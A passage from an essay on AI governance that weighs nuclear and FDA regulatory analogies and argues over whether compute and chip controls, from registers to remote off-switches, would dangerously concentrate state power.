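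State biological programmes face even less outside control, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and each government in practice judges its own purposes. University virologists face stricter controls under the 2026 American policy than defence ministries face from any international body.

The FDA restrains companies well, but it answers to politicians. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency, which was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013 and called it politically motivated. Courts can correct a single decision, but they can't easily replace the expertise an agency loses when its staff leave. In Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)*, a former member of the FDA's drug centre writes that more former colleagues than they can count have recently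 left, some because of layoffs and others out of frustration.

### Who would restrain the most powerful AI developer

The IAEA oversees nuclear material without running enrichment plants, and the FDA oversees medicines without selling them. An AI regulator could likewise inspect training runs or veto releases without building models. This matters because a regulator that owned the most capable models would itself be the most powerful developer.

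The regimes are much less helpful when the danger comes from what the strongest holder does with its own technology. AI has one advantage over nuclear weapons here. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI. A government can license or fine a company, but nobody can license or fine a nuclear power. In principle, a regulator could supervise a developer's internal use of its models as well as its releases.

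The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the exception for governments is already appearing in AI law. Zaidi and Dafoe also give a reason to expect governments to resist limits on AI more strongly than they resisted limits on nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more warheads add little, so it can stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful to a state.

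### The danger that chip control concentrates power

Some critics of strict chip control fear that it would create the kind of unchecked power it is meant to prevent. They argue that uranium in large quantities has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips are general-purpose, so a regulator who wants to know what a chip is doing has to look at what its users are doing. The critics say that nobody has found a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping everyone else's private.

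The intrusion would also have to grow. Take the earlier example of 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability threefold each year, then after five years a developer would need

29,000 / 3⁵ ≈ 120 chips

A regulator who wanted to keep that ability rare would have to monitor server rooms as well as giant data centres, and in many more countries. Whoever ran such a system would control a resource that most of the economy depends on. A government that was already weakening its courts and elections could use the system to make its power permanent.

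*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists more ordinary abuses, such as spying on legitimate research, suppressing commercial competitors and denying computing power for political reasons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that leading AI companies could capture the regulator and use it against academic and open-source developers. It also discusses countries in the "Compute Desert", which have little or no advanced computing and so little prospect of using it to influence AI. These countries could make much the same complaint as India did in 1967.

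Sastry and colleagues share many of these worries but favour some chip controls, provided they are narrow. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They also say that renting enough computing for a run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million when they wrote. Their own figures for chip speed and rental price imply about $500 million, which strengthens their case. A rule this narrow would not cover any private individual or university laboratory.

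This is a good answer to the charge that any chip control means mass surveillance, but a weaker one to the calculation above, because a control that stays narrow will stop covering today's dangerous abilities within a few years. Sastry and colleagues accept this and aim only for a delay, so critics and supporters disagree less than they seem to. The critics object most strongly to a system that would deny everyone an ability indefinitely, and some of them accept export controls and identity checks on large customers.

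Another, more technical reply is that a chip might report only whether a computation followed the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. Governments that negotiate over warheads have developed similar devices, called "information barriers", which confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design. Such a chip would remove much of the opportunity for spying, on the condition, which Sastry and colleagues add, that the technology proves feasible and secure. It would not stop a government from writing unfair rules.

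Legal safeguards address that problem more directly. Sastry and colleagues suggest public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors within the regulator and court review. The US government used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without offering Anthropic a hearing, so it would be unwise to assume such safeguards will appear by themselves. Congress would have to write them into the law that creates the power.

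*The Open-Weight Paradox* also proposes dividing the power, so that no single government, chip maker or regulator could enforce the rules alone. It calls for open technical standards that several countries and manufacturers could use. The reasons are practical as well as political. The paper cites Lennart Heim, a co-author of Sastry's study, who observes that even allied countries might avoid chips that another government could switch off remotely. Divided control is slower and leaves gaps, as DNA screening does, but it is easier to fix a gap in a register of chips than to stop a government that has learned to use an off-switch against its critics.

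Leaving chips unregulated would not spread power evenly, because a few companies already make the advanced chips and own the largest data centres. But Sastry and colleagues note that computing providers do not seem to have used their position for political ends so far, and a company that refuses to rent out chips is less dangerous than a state that can also arrest people. The danger a chip regime adds depends mostly on the authority it gives officials. A register gives them information, much as the IAEA has. A licence for every large run gives them a veto, and a remote off-switch brings them close to the position of the owner proposed in 1946. The case for safeguards grows with each step, and the critics have the better argument about the off-switch.
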